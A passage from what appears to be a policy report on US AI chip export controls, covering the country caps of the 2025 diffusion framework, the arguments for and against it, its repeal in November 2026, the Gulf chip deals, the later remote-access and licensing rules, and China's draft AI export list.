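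The United States could withdraw the operator's status if the operator broke these conditions or if either government ended the agreement. The framework was inconsistent about whether national status always required an agreement. Its security guidelines required one, but another passage said only that the United States might seek one.

The allied company would have been Kenya's quickest route, since it might already have had its authorisation. But only a few companies are that large, and Kenya would have had little control over the data centre. Kenya would have gained some jobs and tax revenue and a faster local service.

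The caps would rarely have mattered for the poorest countries. A country that spent all of the $33 million it might receive from the UN's proposed AI fund on chips would get about 1,100, few enough to qualify for the small-order exemption. The caps would mainly have restricted countries that could afford billions of dollars' worth of chips, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states.

### The case for rationing

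The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that chips and models could be diverted or stolen in any country, including allied ones. Chinese companies had already bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. Stolen model weights would be worse than stolen chips, because a thief could copy them instantly and nobody could get them back. Keeping the largest computing clusters among allies would also give researchers time to study each new generation of models before other countries could train their own.

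The second argument was that the limit gave the United States leverage, because a government that wanted more than 50,000 chips had a strong reason to tighten its security and keep Chinese suppliers out. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", which would let the United States keep asking for such conditions.

This resembles the bargain of access in return for safety rules, but the conditions were mostly about theft, smuggling and ties to China. Trusted operators also needed a credible plan to respect human rights, but they didn't have to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Using chip exports to make AI development safer would have required adding such conditions.

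### The case against it

The ranking offended countries that considered themselves allies. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, so Germany could buy without limit while Poland and Portugal, also NATO members, faced a cap. Companies choosing where to build in Europe would have had a reason to avoid the other 17.

American chip makers also stood to lose sales. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, critics argued that restricted buyers would turn to other suppliers, whose products would then improve until they matched American ones.

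That was a weak argument in 2025, because China had few chips to spare. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Four countries buying up to their ordinary caps would have needed that many, and Chinese companies wanted those chips too. The argument is stronger over a decade. A country that expects to hit a cap has a reason to support a second supplier early, and China would have had a reason to build more factories to supply it.

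Countries that wanted to keep their independence also objected that their operators had to give up Chinese equipment to get the largest allocations, and would then depend on the United States for replacement chips. The framework allowed them to buy chips up to a cap but did not promise a steady supply, so a seller short of chips could still sell them all to Americans.

### Withdrawn in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

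On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, officials said the framework would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. They promised a replacement.

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* still showed the rules for trusted operators in August 2026. The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of a new chip rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the repeal removed most of the framework, including the control on model weights. The Bureau kept both an exemption for companies that make or store chips and its worldwide authority over chips made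 abroad with American technology.

The framework fixed its quotas through 2027 so that companies could plan, but the government abandoned them after four months. A country that had signed an agreement or refitted a data centre to qualify for chips would then have had no claim to them.

### Packages and deals

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government can offer loans, guarantees and diplomatic support for the packages it selects. The programme is meant to sell more American AI abroad rather than limit how much each country can have. Cheap loans could help a middle-income country buy a package, but the country would still have to pay for it.

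The largest deals have been with Gulf states. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the Emirates promised to help finance American data centres at least as large as their own.

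In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to the Saudi company Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000 by NVIDIA's published speeds, nearly four times that of an H100. Each company could therefore buy the equivalent of up to about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times what the framework's ordinary cap would have allowed its whole country.

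Both governments had money, cheap energy and something to offer the United States, all of which Malawi lacks. A uniform cap gave small and poor countries the same formal terms as rich ones, but in individual deals, countries with more bargaining power get better terms.

### The rules since January 2026

Even China gained a legal route to some advanced chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule allowing case-by-case licences for chips, including NVIDIA's H200, that have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. By the framework's measure, the H200 is as powerful as the H100s in the Kenyan example. Trump had announced a month earlier that the US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales to China, which is a way of sharing the gains from AI with Americans only.

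The November 2026 rule tightened access again. Chinese companies can avoid limits on buying chips by renting them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop this.

A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China or another embargoed country with more than 12 million TPP, the computing power of about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future shipments.

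The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a risk of smuggling. It also restores an older licence requirement for a list of countries that includes the Gulf states. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for American companies operating in the five newly added countries. A Brazilian cloud company must therefore apply for a licence to build a data centre in São Paulo, while an American competitor can build one there if its supplier files reports.

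These rules would make the planned data centre in Kenya much easier to build. Kenya is on neither list, so the investors could import 60,000 chips without a cap or a government agreement. They would need a licence only if they rented too much of the data centre to companies from China or other countries in the embargoed group. But some data centres in developing countries may depend on Chinese customers to pay for construction, and those projects have become riskier.

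### China's draft controls

China is considering its own export rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list, published on 16 October, of 23 AI technologies that would need export licences. The list includes some models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and technology for computing clusters. The controls would cover installing a restricted model abroad, but not using it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

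The American framework made the same distinction between using a model and holding a copy, but it let developers publish model weights without a licence. China's draft exempts technology that is already public and offers a simplified licence for open-source exports, so a company might need approval before releasing its next open-weight model.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A refusal or a long delay would leave countries that rely on free Chinese models with older versions.

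### Whose access has widened

Computing power was highly concentrated when the framework appeared. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Researchers at Oxford found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries, and American or Chinese companies owned many of them.

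Since then, legal access has widened most for the Gulf states and for American companies building abroad. It has also widened for most other middle-group countries, because they no longer face a cap. Local companies in Brazil and the four South-East Asian countries have less freedom than they had before November. These are changes in what the rules allow, and the approvals for G42 and Humain do not show how many chips have arrived. The Bureau had planned to publish regular updates on how much of the national caps buyers had used, which would have made the comparison easier, but that plan ended with the framework.

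Very little has changed for the poorest countries outside the embargoed group, because the framework already let them buy more chips than they could afford.
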